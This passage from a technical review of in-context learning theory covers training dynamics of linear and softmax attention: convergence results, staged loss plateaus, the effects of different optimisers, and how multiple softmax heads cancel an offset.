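All of these convergence results assume that the inputs in every prompt come from the same distribution. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* analyzes how deep linear attention trains both with and without this assumption. Most of its analysis concerns a looped network as the dimension and the prompt length grow in proportion.

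When inputs are white and training starts at zero, gradient flow keeps the key-query matrix a multiple of the identity. The trained network performs $L$ steps of gradient descent with the best common step size. With as many examples as dimensions, one layer leaves about half of the error, while an unlimited number of layers leaves none. As prompts grow very long, the advantage of extra layers disappears.

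The same holds for unevenly spread inputs if their covariance never changes. But the learned preconditioner is as sensitive to a change in covariance as that of the one-layer head, and extra layers make the failure worse. If a test prompt has three times the training covariance, each layer multiplies the remaining error by $1 - 3 = -2$. With one layer, the squared error is 4 times that of always answering zero, and with four layers it is 256 times.

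The researchers then rotated the covariance at random from prompt to prompt, so that no fixed matrix could undo it. Gradient flow leads to plain gradient descent without a preconditioner, and now depth helps however long the prompts are. They also limited the width $m$, the number of input features the network can use, and let the variances of the input directions fall off as a power law with exponent $\nu$. A second exponent, $\beta$, describes how little of the signal lies in the weak directions. After training time $t$, the loss is approximately

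$$\mathcal{L} \approx c_1\, t^{-\beta/(2+\beta)} + c_2\, m^{-\nu\beta} + c_3\, L^{-\beta} + c_4\, N^{-\nu\beta}.$$

The terms add up, so the scarcest resource limits performance no matter how much the others grow. Making a network wider stops helping once depth becomes the bottleneck, and vice versa. The best use of a fixed amount of computation is to scale depth $L$ in proportion to $m^\nu$, where $m$ is the width. For $\nu = 1.5$, a network twice as wide should be about 2.8 times as deep. Training the keys, queries and values separately changes the exponent of the first term (for $\beta = 1$, from 1/3 to 5/7) but does not change the effect of depth.

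The theory also covers networks whose layers have their own weights. If all the weights start at zero, gradient flow keeps the layers equal, and the loss falls exactly as in the looped network. This result requires the layers to start exactly equal. In the two-layer example with 10 examples per prompt, equal step sizes were a saddle point, so a small initial difference between the layers would grow and training would end at a different solution with a lower loss. The evidence for softmax attention trained with Adam is experimental, and depth helped there too.

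Sharing weights between layers also affects robustness. In a follow-up, *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) considered prompts whose covariances have eigenvalues between 1 and $\kappa$. To solve all such prompts, layers of the restricted form need on the order of $\sqrt\kappa$ steps, and unrestricted layers need on the order of $\log\kappa$. Weights exist that match both bounds. For the restricted form, these weights implement Chebyshev iteration, a classical method that changes the step size at each step.

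Letting the layers differ can make a network fail on data unlike its training data. A two-layer network with step sizes 1 and 1/10 makes no error if every eigenvalue in training is either 1 or 10, but at an eigenvalue of 5 it multiplies the error by $(1-5)(1-0.5) = -2$. A looped network must use the same step size in every loop. With a step size of 2/11, it only reduces the error by a factor of 9/11 per loop for the eigenvalues 1 and 10, but it does better for every eigenvalue in between. Gatmiry and colleagues proved more generally that networks with separate layers can reach zero training loss and still fail after a change in the data that is exponentially small in the depth, while the minimisers for looped networks also work on most distributions over the same range. The theorems describe where the loss is lowest but don't establish which minimum training reaches.

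Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, do prove a training result for changing covariances. Each input combines two kinds of data, such as an image and its caption, that share one hidden factor, and how this factor appears in the inputs changes with every prompt. No single linear or softmax attention layer can learn this task, regardless of the number of heads. They proved that gradient flow trains a deep linear network with restricted weights to the best possible predictor as the depth and the prompt length grow. Unlike a standard transformer, their network feeds the raw inputs back in at every layer.

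### Softmax networks of any depth

For softmax attention, *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* has the only convergence theorem that covers any number of layers trained at the same time. Earlier proofs for several softmax layers cover training one layer at a time, on a different problem in which the tokens depend on each other through a hidden graph.

The task is linear regression with a fixed linear map $\Phi$. The network receives the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the whole training set as its tokens and must output $\Phi x_i$ for each. Because it does not receive the labels as input, it cannot infer the rule from examples, as in-context learning requires, and has to store $\Phi$ in its weights. The paper mentions in-context learning as a possible extension.

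The proof uses the fact that softmax attention over many normally distributed tokens is almost linear in the query, so each layer acts approximately as a matrix. The researchers found new coordinates for the weights in which the layers' contributions simply add up:

$$\text{loss} \approx \text{noise} + \frac12 \Big\| \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \tilde U_\ell \tilde V_\ell^\top - X_\star \Big\|_F^2,$$

where $X_\star$ is the correction that the layers must supply together. Mathematicians know this as matrix factorisation, a much better understood problem than training a transformer. Gradient descent in these coordinates amounts to a preconditioned step on the original weights. It requires centring and rescaling the tokens at every layer, and the researchers call this optimiser Hera.

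The theorem, however, applies to a variant called Hera-PSD, which forces each layer's contribution to have no negative eigenvalues and adds a penalty that keeps the factors balanced. The theorem also assumes that $X_\star$ is symmetric with only positive eigenvalues. Under these conditions, when training starts from small random weights, the excess error falls exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor that shrinks roughly as $1/n$ and does not rise with depth.

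The proof does not cover plain Hera, which did better than Hera-PSD in practice. The researchers trained three-layer networks to forecast the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion. After 4,096 updates, the average test error was 0.041 for Hera, 0.27 for Hera-PSD and 2.2 for AdamW, a variant of Adam widely used to train transformers. The guarantee depends on a purpose-built optimiser, so it does not carry over to ordinary gradient descent, even on this simpler task.

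### The case without a proof

As of late 2026, nobody has proved convergence for several softmax layers with separate weights, trained together by ordinary gradient descent on prompts that each follow a new rule. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (September 2026) lists looped linear networks and one-layer softmax networks among the known convergence results for in-context learning. A November survey by Barnfield and colleagues adds deep linear attention. The theory of deep linear attention is also incomplete. It covers separate layers only when they start out equal, and there is no guarantee that training from random weights reaches Ahn and colleagues' critical points. For such networks, the evidence that training finds a multi-step algorithm still comes from experiments.

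## 2025: why the loss stalls and then drops in linear attention

For a single layer of linear attention, theory can describe the whole course of training. The 2023 convergence theorem established where training ends, but its guaranteed rate is too slow to predict when the loss will fall, and von Oswald and colleagues could not explain the long flat stretches in some of their runs. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. It analyzes multi-head layers trained on in-context linear regression, with noiseless labels and inputs that vary more in some directions than others, both when the key and query weights are merged into one matrix and when they are separate. Given enough heads, both versions can compute the same functions, and training leads both to the same one. The loss drops only once with merged weights,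 but it can drop once for every input dimension with separate weights.

### Merged weights: one plateau, one drop

A layer whose $H$ heads attend through the inputs and read only the labels predicts

$$\hat y = \sum_{h=1}^{H} u_h\, \beta^\top W_h\, x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i.$$

Under gradient flow on the population loss, the weights obey

$$\tau \frac{dW_h}{dt} = u_h R, \qquad \tau \frac{du_h}{dt} = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(R^\top W_h\right), \qquad R = \Lambda^2 - \Gamma\Lambda \Big(\sum_h u_h W_h\Big) \Lambda,$$

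where the learning rate sets the time constant $\tau$, and $\Lambda$ and $\Gamma$ are the input covariance and the matrix built from it in the 2023 theorem. The matrix $R$ measures what the layer still has to learn. As with a single head, training can stand still only at the global minimum, where $R$ is zero and $\sum_h u_h W_h = \Gamma^{-1}$, or at a saddle where every $u_h$ is zero and the layer outputs zero.

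The length of the plateau follows from what happens near the saddle. While the weights are tiny, $R$ is almost exactly $\Lambda^2$. Let $p_h$ be the component of $W_h$ in the direction of $\Lambda^2$. The equations then reduce to

$$\tau \frac{dp_h}{dt} = \|\Lambda^2\|_F\, u_h, \qquad \tau \frac{du_h}{dt} = \|\Lambda^2\|_F\, p_h,$$

so the sum $u_h + p_h$ grows exponentially while the difference shrinks. If the weights start at scale $w_0$, the sum reaches a size of order one after about

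$$t_{\text{escape}} \approx \frac{\tau}{\|\Lambda^2\|_F} \ln\frac{1}{w_0}.$$

Because of the logarithm, the plateau's length depends only weakly on the starting scale. Reducing the scale of the starting weights from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the plateau, since $\ln(1/0.001)$ is 6.9 and $\ln(1/0.000001)$ is 13.8.

For white inputs and a very small start, Zhang, Singh and colleagues solved the whole path. The layer then predicts $\sigma(t)\, \beta^\top x_q$ at every moment. It carries out one gradient step on the examples throughout training, and the only thing that changes is the learning rate $\sigma$ of that step. With $c = 1 + (d+1)/N$,

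$$\tau \frac{d\sigma}{dt} = 2\sqrt d\; \sigma\,(1 - c\,\sigma), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{e^{2\sqrt d\, t/\tau}}{c\left(e^{2\sqrt d\, t/\tau} - 1\right) + \sqrt d / w_0^2}.$$

This is an S-shaped curve that levels off at $1/c$, and the loss along it is $d\,(1 - 2\sigma + c\,\sigma^2)$. In the earlier worked case with $d = 5$ and $N = 40$, the learning rate ends at 0.87. It reaches half that value at $3.2\,\tau$ from a starting scale of 0.001, and at $6.3\,\tau$ from a starting scale of 0.000001. The climb from a tenth to nine tenths of the final value takes about one $\tau$ in both cases, so a smaller starting scale delays the drop in loss but doesn't slow it.

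There is no such closed formula when the input variances are unequal, because the key-query matrices change direction as they grow. They line up with $\Lambda^2$ during the plateau and later rotate towards $\Gamma^{-1}$. For example, with input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 examples per prompt, $\Lambda^2$ weights the strongest direction 16 times as heavily as the weakest, while $\Gamma^{-1}$ weights the strongest less than a third as heavily as the weakest. The matrices of all the heads stay nearly parallel throughout, so eight heads together compute roughly what one head could.

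The analysis treats the layer as a two-layer linear network whose inputs are products of the prompt's entries. Zhang, Singh and colleagues note that existing convergence proofs for deep linear networks therefore extend to linear attention with many heads, a case the 2023 theorem does not cover. They do not write out the resulting theorem, and they still start the unused blocks of the weight matrices at zero.

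### Separate keys and queries add saddle points

When keys and queries are separate, practical transformers give each head low-rank ones, usually with the rank times the number of heads equal to the dimension. The simplest case is rank one, where a head has a single key vector $k_h$ and a single query vector $q_h$, and $W_h = k_h q_h^\top$. The weights now obey

$$\tau \frac{du_h}{dt} = k_h^\top R\, q_h, \qquad \tau \frac{dk_h}{dt} = u_h R\, q_h, \qquad \tau \frac{dq_h}{dt} = u_h R^\top k_h.$$

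The gradient of a merged head with a nonzero $u_h$ depends on the whole of $R$. The gradient of a rank-one head depends on $R$ only through $R\,q_h$ and $R^\top k_h$, which vanish if the head's vectors point in directions that the layer already handles. The layer can therefore stall with part of the task unlearned.

Let $e_1, \dots, e_d$ be the eigenvectors of the input covariance, the independent directions in which the inputs vary, and let $\lambda_1 > \dots > \lambda_d$ be the variances along them. The matrix $\Gamma$ has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $\gamma_j = (1 + 1/N)\lambda_j + \mathrm{tr}(\Lambda)/N$. For every subset $S$ of the eigenvectors, the layer has fixed points at which

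$$\sum_h u_h k_h q_h^\top = \sum_{j \in S} \frac{1}{\gamma_j}\, e_j e_j^\top, \qquad R = \sum_{j \notin S} \lambda_j^2\, e_j e_j^\top.$$

At such a point, the layer solves the task along the directions in $S$ and ignores the others. There are $2^d$ possible subsets $S$, so with four input dimensions, training can stall at 16 different functions. Only two of these, the ones for the empty set and the full set, also occur with merged weights.

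### Each head learns one direction

Starting from small weights, training visits only $d + 1$ of these fixed points, in a predictable order. While a head's weights are small and $u_h$ is positive, the component of $k_h + q_h$ along $e_j$ grows by the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{\lambda_j^2}{\tau} \int u_h\, dt\right).$$

If $u_h$ is negative, the difference $k_h - q_h$ grows in the same way, and the two minus signs cancel in the prediction. Because growth is exponential, moderate differences in variance produce large differences in growth. With variances of 0.4 and 0.3, the component along the second eigenvector grows only 49-fold while the component along the first grows a thousandfold, so the head lines up with the direction of greatest variance.

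Heads also differ in when they take off. Since the growth rate of a head rises with its own size, one head pulls away while the others stay near zero. Once it has lined up with $e_j$ and its three parts have equal size, so that $k = q = u\,e_j$, a single equation describes it:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = \lambda_j^2\, u^2 \left(1 - \gamma_j u^3\right).$$

The weight stops growing at $u = \gamma_j^{-1/3}$. By then $R$ has no component along $e_j$, so the remaining heads don't grow in that direction, and the next head to grow aligns with the strongest direction not yet learned. Learning each direction $e_j$ lowers the loss by $\lambda_j^2/\gamma_j$, which is close to $\lambda_j$ when prompts are long.

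Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested this with four input dimensions, 31 examples per prompt, four heads and variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The formula predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. In six runs from different random starts, the loss fell in four abrupt drops and plateaued at the predicted levels. At each drop, one head's key vector turned towards a new eigenvector. The numerical solution of the one-variable equation closely matched the measured value weights.

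They proved that the fixed points exist. The claim that training visits them in this order relies on an approximation in which the learned heads are perfectly aligned and the other heads are zero. Simulations support the order.

The waiting time differs sharply from the merged case. Near zero the equation is $\tau\, du/dt = \lambda_j^2 u^2$, so a head that starts at $u_0$ needs about

$$\frac{\tau}{\lambda_j^2\, u_0}$$

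to take off. Making the start a thousand times smaller now makes the wait a thousand times longer instead of doubling it. The difference comes from the number of small factors. Two small factors that feed each other grow exponentially, which gives a logarithm. With three, growth is proportional to the square of the size, as it was for Chen and colleagues' softmax heads.

Runs with various starting scales are consistent with this. With merged weights, Zhang, Singh and colleagues lowered the scale from 0.1 to 0.000001 and still saw the loss drop within about 2,000 steps. With separate weights, they varied the scale only between 0.8 and 0.02 and plotted 10,000 steps. At the largest scales, the plateaus disappeared in both models and the loss decayed smoothly. Practical initialisations often lie between these extremes, and the loss curves there looked like a mixture of the two.

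The formula also explains why the last plateau is the longest. With equal starting weights, the direction with variance 0.1 takes 16 times as long as the one with variance 0.4. The timing of later drops also varies more between runs, because it depends on the random start and on how the head changed before the drop. This sensitivity may partly explain why von Oswald and colleagues saw such uneven training times. They also trained keys and queries separately, but they used Adam and full-rank heads.

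### Stopping early gives a different algorithm

After $m$ drops, and for long prompts, the layer predicts

$$\hat y \approx w^\top \sum_{j=1}^{m} e_j e_j^\top x_q.$$

This is principal component regression, a classical method that fits a rule using only the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most. In the four-dimensional experiment, if training stops on the plateau after the second drop, the network gets the hidden rule about right along two directions and treats it as zero along the other two. For a query in either of those other two directions, it predicts zero however many examples the prompt contains. Its loss is 0.38, far better than the 1 of a network that always answers zero, so one could not tell from the loss alone that it uses a different algorithm from the fully trained network.

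The principal components here are those of the training distribution. The network stores them in its key and query vectors rather than computing them from the examples in the prompt. If the inputs of a test prompt vary most in some other direction, the network still uses the stored components.

After all $d$ drops, the layer multiplies $\beta$ by $\Gamma^{-1}$, just as the merged layer does. Zhang, Singh and colleagues call this least squares, a description that is accurate for long prompts with the training covariance. Under a covariate shift, the layer makes the same errors as any other single linear layer because its matrix is fixed.

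Merged and rank-one heads compute this common function with different weights. A merged head can hold all of $\Gamma^{-1}$, as in the 2022 construction with its identity matrix, while rank-one heads divide it up, with one eigenvector each. Rank-one heads can produce the function in very many ways, and training from small initial weights selects one of them. Zhang, Singh and colleagues proved that this arrangement, the one in their approximation, has the smallest sum of squared weights of them all.

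A convergence proof for merged weights may therefore correctly show what function training ends at, but not how long the loss stalls or which algorithms the model learns along the way. The theorem in *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, for instance, uses a merged key-query matrix.

### Higher rank, vector labels and softmax

Giving each head more than one key-query pair shortens some of the plateaus. With eight input dimensions and nine heads, the loss plateaued at eight levels when each head had one pair (rank 1), at four levels with rank 2 and at two with rank 4. All the pairs in a head share one value weight. The first pair learns slowly while that weight grows from near zero. Once the weight is large, the remaining pairs learn their directions quickly. A long plateau therefore appears only when training needs a new head, which happens each time the number of learned directions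 reaches a multiple of the rank.

Merging does not always remove the stages. Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, analysed one linear head with merged weights whose labels are vectors of the same length as the inputs. The output weight is then a full matrix, so each eigenvector of the input covariance has its own pair of numbers, one in the output matrix and one in the key-query matrix. Each pair follows its own S-shaped curve, and the time it needs is proportional to

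$$\frac{1}{\lambda_j^2} \ln \frac{1}{w_0}.$$

The loss falls in stages, as with separate rank-one heads, but each stall lengthens only logarithmically because only two factors have to grow. When the labels are single numbers, all directions of a merged head share a single $u$ and start growing at the same time.

Their solution requires the hidden rules to share the eigenvectors of the input covariance, which is a strong restriction. Their proofs assume that the unused blocks of the weight matrices start at zero, but in their experiments, training pushed these blocks towards zero when they started at small nonzero values.

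Zhang, Singh and colleagues also made the task more like language modelling by having the layers predict each label from the examples before it, so prompt lengths ranged from 1 to 31. The formulas depend on prompt length only through the average of $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. This average is 0.13, compared with 0.03 when every prompt has 31 examples, so the trained layer takes a step suited to prompts of about eight examples. The pattern of plateaus stayed the same. It also appeared in 32 and 64 dimensions, with noisier loss curves. In those higher dimensions, the plots for separate weights extend to about 400,000 steps, while 10,000 to 20,000 steps were enough to show the drop with merged weights.

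However, the formulas for the pure in-context case apply only if the hidden rules average to zero. When some training prompts used the same fixed rule, the layer learned to store that rule in its weights as well as to infer rules from the examples, and the formulas no longer applied.

The evidence for softmax attention is experimental. In the same four-dimensional setting, the loss dropped abruptly once for a softmax layer with merged weights and several times for one with separate rank-one keys and queries, with much slower training between drops. For a different softmax problem, *Focus and Dilution* derives a sequence of saddle points and shows that the time training spends near each one grows with the logarithm of $1/w_0$.

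### Optimisers that take another route

All of this describes plain gradient descent, whose steps shrink with the gradient, so it slows down near a saddle. Muon, a recent optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its V4 language model, instead sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's update to about one, so weak directions move as fast as strong ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) studied a simplified version, spectral gradient flow, which has no momentum and computes the singular values exactly.

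They applied it to the same linear attention layer, with as many rank-one heads as input dimensions. Near the start, the three parts of every head grow linearly at the same constant rate, so after time $t$ each product $u_h k_h q_h^\top$ has size $t^3$. For long prompts, the head for eigenvector $e_j$ is finished when this product reaches $1/\lambda_j$, which happens at

$$t_j \propto \lambda_j^{-1/3}.$$

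The layer never stays near a saddle for long, and all the heads learn at the same time. For variances of 0.4 and 0.1, the weaker direction takes 1.6 times as long to learn as the stronger one, compared with 16 times under gradient descent. The starting scale has little effect.

Stopping training early then gives another algorithm. Until the first head finishes, all the products are equal, so their sum is a multiple of the identity and the layer implements a plain gradient step with a small learning rate, as in the 2022 construction. Training with gradient descent to a comparable stage would have learned one or two directions almost completely and none of the others.

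The theorem assumes that each head starts out pointing along its own eigenvector. Gradient descent has to find that alignment, and the theorem does not show that the simplified Muon would find it from random weights. Dragutinović and colleagues also argue that the slower route has benefits. They trained two-layer softmax transformers to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers, with steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent handled an unseen step of −2 nearly as well as a step of 2, while the one trained with Muon did poorly on it. This task is not linear regression, where both routes lead to the same global minimum, so the experiment shows a disadvantage of Muon's route only where several solutions fit the training data.

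A milder change comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes the gradient at a nearby point with a higher loss and so steers away from sharp minima. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, applied it to the rank-one model. To first order, and under a condition on the size $\rho$ of the perturbation, the fixed points stay the same, and early in training a head obeys

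$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = \lambda_j^2\, u^2 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt 3}\, \lambda_j^2\, u.$$

They proved that the learning times of the directions become more even. The factor $\lambda_j^2$ still multiplies both terms, so the weakest direction remains the slowest. Under the equation, a weight also grows only if it exceeds about $1.15\rho$, so the result applies only to perturbations smaller than the starting weights. In simulations over 25 runs, the drops were more evenly spaced than under gradient descent and the median test loss was lower.

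### Hidden rules from a few directions

The loss can fall in stages even when the inputs are white, if the hidden rules vary more along some directions than others. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* draws the rules from two families, each confined to its own low-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces share some directions. Because both families use the shared directions, the rules vary twice as much along them as along the others.

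In a single linear head with separately trained keys and queries, the strengths of all directions start equal at a small value $\alpha$. Those for the shared directions grow first. The others follow the approximate relation

$$s_{\text{other}} \approx \sqrt{\alpha\, s_{\text{shared}}},$$

so they are still tiny when the shared ones are finished. By then the value weight, which all directions use, has become large, and the remaining directions need a time of order $\ln(1/\alpha)$ instead of $1/\alpha$. Most of the plateau is thus time spent on what the two families have in common.

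The paper compares this with training on a single family of rules that covers all the same directions evenly. If $\kappa$ is the fraction of each family's directions that it shares with the other family, the ratio of the plateau lengths for small $\alpha$ is

$$\frac{1 + \kappa}{1 + \sqrt{\kappa}}.$$

The mixture is faster whenever $\kappa$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, with a maximum gain of about 17% at $\kappa \approx 0.17$. In the paper's simulated example, each family has eight directions and shares six of them, so $\kappa$ is 0.75 and the formula gives a gain of about 6%. With no overlap there is no gain. The derivation relies on the approximate relation above, which the simulations support.

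The subspaces also determine which rules the trained head can handle. It works for every rule that combines directions from the training families, including combinations that had zero probability during training. It fails on the part of a rule that lies outside the subspaces, because no training prompt required it to learn those directions.

### Finite steps and small batches

The finite steps and small batches of real training can throw a run out of a region that full-batch training would never leave. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries*, worked this out exactly for a linear attention layer in a special case that reduces to two numbers. After rescaling, one full-batch step is

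$$a \leftarrow a - (ab - \mu)\,b, \qquad b \leftarrow b - (ab - \mu)\,a,$$

where $\mu$ combines the learning rate with the spread of the data and the size of the labels. This is the two-weight example again, now with large steps. For $0 < \mu < 2$, a run that starts inside the ellipse

$$\frac{(a+b)^2}{2+\mu} + \frac{(a-b)^2}{2-\mu} = 4$$

stays inside it. With $\mu = 0.6$, the minimum on the line $a = b$ is at 0.77 and the edge of the ellipse is at 1.61.

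Each small batch has its own curvature and labels, and so its own ellipse or none at all. The batch updates average to the full-batch update, but a run at the edge of the full-batch ellipse still moves outward on average. The quantity that measures the run's position relative to the edge is quadratic in the update, so random deviations in either direction add to it instead of cancelling.

For a given position and learning rate, the probability that a single step crosses the edge falls at least exponentially as the batch grows. Balasubramanian simulated a population with two types of prompt and counted how many of 4,000 runs left the ellipse within 500 steps. Almost all did with one prompt per batch, 96% with two and 7% with four. In this example, training with any finite batch size eventually diverges if it continues forever, though larger batches can delay this for a very long time.

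The reduction is exact only if the queries in a batch all point along one line and the prompts share an eigenvector. For independent prompts, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. Four small softmax transformers trained on Wikipedia text matched this pattern in one respect, in that smaller batches in the first step increased the average curvature of the loss more.

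## 2025: what several softmax heads learn on a single task

A softmax head that handles a task alone learns to act as a kernel smoother, but several heads working on the same task learn something different. Von Oswald and colleagues saw the first sign of this when adding a second softmax head brought the layer's output closer to that of a gradient step, which tuning the learning rate and starting weights of a single head had failed to do. In linear layers, a second head had only made training more reliable, but in softmax layers it also changes what the layer can compute.

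### How two heads cancel an offset

Suppose a softmax head has the key-query matrix $\omega I$ and reads only the labels. If $\omega$ is small, then $e^s \approx 1 + s$, and the weight on example $i$ is

$$p_i(\omega) \approx \frac1N\Big(1 + \omega\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_q\Big), \qquad \bar x = \frac1N\sum_j x_j.$$

The average input $\bar x$ appears because the softmax divides by the sum of all the exponentials. The head therefore returns the average label, which does not depend on the query, plus a small term that resembles a gradient step. The useful term is of size $\omega$, so the output weight has to be large, which also magnifies the average label.

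A head with $-\omega$ returns the same average label and the opposite small term. Subtracting one head from the other, with output weights $\mu$ and $-\mu$, gives

$$\hat y = \mu \sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,\big[p_i(\omega) - p_i(-\omega)\big] \approx \frac{2\mu\omega}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i - \bar x)\cdot x_q.$$

This is one gradient step from zero with learning rate $2\mu\omega$, on inputs shifted so that they average to zero.

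For a prompt with the examples $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$, a query of 1, and $\omega = 0.1$, the positive head puts weights 0.475 and 0.525 on the two labels and returns 1.52498. The negative head swaps the weights and returns 1.47502. The difference is 0.04996, close to the formula's 0.05. At $\omega = 1$ the difference is 0.462 while the formula gives 0.5, so the cancellation yields a gradient step only when $\omega$ is small.

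Centring the inputs changes the prediction a lot in this tiny prompt. With a learning rate of 1, the centred step predicts 0.25 and the plain step 2.5, while the right answer is 1. When inputs vary around zero, $\bar x$ shrinks as prompts get longer, and so does the difference between the two steps. For normally distributed inputs and noiseless labels, the best plain step leaves a fraction $1 - N/(N+d+1)$ of the loss that always answering zero would give, and the best centred step leaves $1 - (N-1)/(N+d)$. With 10 examples in 10 dimensions these are 0.52 and 0.55, so centring leaves slightly more loss, which may explain part of the gap that remained in von Oswald and colleagues' two-head experiment.

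The cancellation also appeared in the trained weights. Each head's key-query matrix, scaled by the head's output weight, was roughly diagonal, with unwanted entries off the diagonal. Those entries had nearly the same size and opposite signs in the two heads, so the sum of the two scaled matrices was almost exactly diagonal.

### Training from random weights

To study this solution, He and colleagues trained one softmax layer on prompts with 40 examples in 5 dimensions. The label noise had variance 0.1, and they scaled the rules so that always answering zero gives a loss of 1 on top of the noise. They trained the key, query, value and output matrices separately, starting from PyTorch's default random weights, with 500,000 steps of Adam.

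For any number of heads, each key-query matrix became a multiple $\omega$ of the identity on the inputs, and each head read only the labels, with an output strength $\mu$ of the same sign as $\omega$. Four numbers therefore describe a two-head layer that has 288 weights. The values depend on how many heads there are:

| Layer | Key-query scale $\omega$ | Output strength $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
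| Two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.50 and −3.50 |

The single head is the kernel smoother derived by Chen and colleagues, whose formula gives $\omega = 1/\sqrt d = 0.45$ here. The two-head layer performs a centred gradient step with a learning rate of about 0.89. In a run with four heads, one head was positive, two were negative, and the fourth shrank to zero. The positive and negative outputs again summed to about 3.5 and −3.5. Layers with two, three and four heads thus learned nearly the same function with different weights, and their errors were the same.

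These patterns appeared early in training and then persisted. The output strengths grew steadily, while the size of $\omega$ first rose and then fell.

The exponential in the softmax is not essential. He and colleagues replaced it with $1 + \tanh(s)$, $1 + Cs$ and $(1 + Cs)^2$, still dividing by the sum over examples. Two-head layers again learned an opposite pair, with learning rates between 0.88 and 1.01. The cancellation needs only a function that is approximately linear near zero, with a positive slope. The choice of function did affect the path the weights took during training.

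### Why one head stops at $1/\sqrt d$ and several do not

For long prompts and heads of this form, He and colleagues derived an approximation to the population loss. In terms of the sums $m_k = \sum_h \mu_h \omega_h^k$, it reads

$$\tilde L = \sigma^2 + (1 - m_1)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \frac{d^k}{k!}\, m_k^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The number $m_1$ is the share of the right answer that the layer recovers on average. The sum is the random error that comes from having only $N$ examples. Its $k = 0$ term is the magnified average label, and its $k = 1$ term is the random error of the gradient step itself.

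With a single head, $m_k = \mu\omega^k$ and the sum equals $\mu^2 e^{d\omega^2}$, which is the random error in Chen and colleagues' analysis. At their best scale, $\omega = 1/\sqrt d$, this error is $e\,d\,m_1^2$. A smaller $\omega$ would need a larger $\mu$ to keep $m_1$ the same, and that would magnify the average label.

With an opposite pair, every $m_k$ with even $k$ is zero, including the average label. The sum becomes

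$$m_1^2\,\frac{\sinh(d\omega^2)}{\omega^2},$$

which falls towards $d\,m_1^2$ as $\omega$ shrinks. The factor $e$ disappears, and nothing stops $\omega$ from going to zero while $\mu$ grows without limit. In He and colleagues' setting, the approximation gives a loss of 0.27 above the noise for the best single head and 0.12 for the pair. Chen and colleagues showed that even one softmax head behaves like linear attention when examples far outnumber dimensions, so on very long prompts both errors are small, but their ratio remains.

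A layer with finitely many heads and finite weights can therefore approach the lowest value but never reach it. He and colleagues proved this for layers in which all active heads have the same size of $\omega$ and both signs occur, and the formula above extends it to any layer of this form. Reaching the lowest value would require every $m_k$ except $m_1$ to be zero, but then the outputs at each nonzero $\omega$ must cancel, which makes $m_1$ zero as well.

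At the learned $\omega$ of 0.13, the approximate loss is only about 0.0001 above its limit. He and colleagues describe the loss landscape as a river valley, with steep walls and a floor that slopes gently down towards the limit. Finite steps bounce between the walls, so the final $\omega$ depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps.

### What they proved and what they observed

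The approximation to the loss has a proven error bound that shrinks as prompts get longer, provided that $\omega$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log N/d}$ and $\mu$ at most of order $N^{1/5}$. For any fixed prompt length, $\mu$ eventually grows past its limit. He and colleagues acknowledge that they have no optimality guarantee for the true loss, but they prove that the pair's predictions converge to those of the centred step as $\omega$ shrinks. The centred step's loss can be calculated exactly, and the step's best learning rate is $N/(N + d(1+\sigma^2))$, or 0.88 here, close to the learned 0.89.

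Their account of how the patterns arise follows the largest terms of the gradient. While the weights are small, and up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{d\mu_h}{dt} \approx (1 - c\,m_1)\,\omega_h - \frac{1+\sigma^2}{N}\, m_0, \qquad \frac{d\omega_h}{dt} \approx (1 - c\,m_1)\,\mu_h, \qquad c = 1 + \frac{(1+\sigma^2)\,d}{N}.$$

The first terms push each of $\mu_h$ and $\omega_h$ toward the sign of the other until the signs agree, as with the two weights of the toy example. The term with $m_0$ changes every output strength by the same amount until they sum to zero. Once $c\,m_1$ is close to 1, the smaller terms dominate. For a given total output strength, these terms are lowest when all the active heads have the same size of $\omega$, so the sizes become equal last. This argument is based on which terms dominate and does not prove convergence from random weights.

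For two heads that start at $\omega = \mu = (\alpha, -\alpha)$, He and colleagues proved that gradient flow on the approximate loss keeps the heads exactly opposite. Both numbers grow exponentially at first. In a simulation with $d = 5$, $\omega$ then peaked at 0.57, above the best value for a single head, and declined. A heuristic calculation suggests that it eventually falls like $1/\sqrt t$, so quadrupling the training time roughly halves it. These equations treat $\omega$ and $\mu$ as the trained parameters, but the real layer trains the factors behind them. That difference greatly changed the length of the plateau in linear attention, so the timing may not carry over to the real layer.

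*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) proves a more general theorem for layers with a very large number of softmax heads. With merged key-query matrices and a sufficiently spread-out random start, if gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. This condition may fail for in-context regression. If the true loss behaves like He and colleagues' approximation, it has no minimum at finite weights, so the flow cannot converge.

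### Comparison with the best possible error

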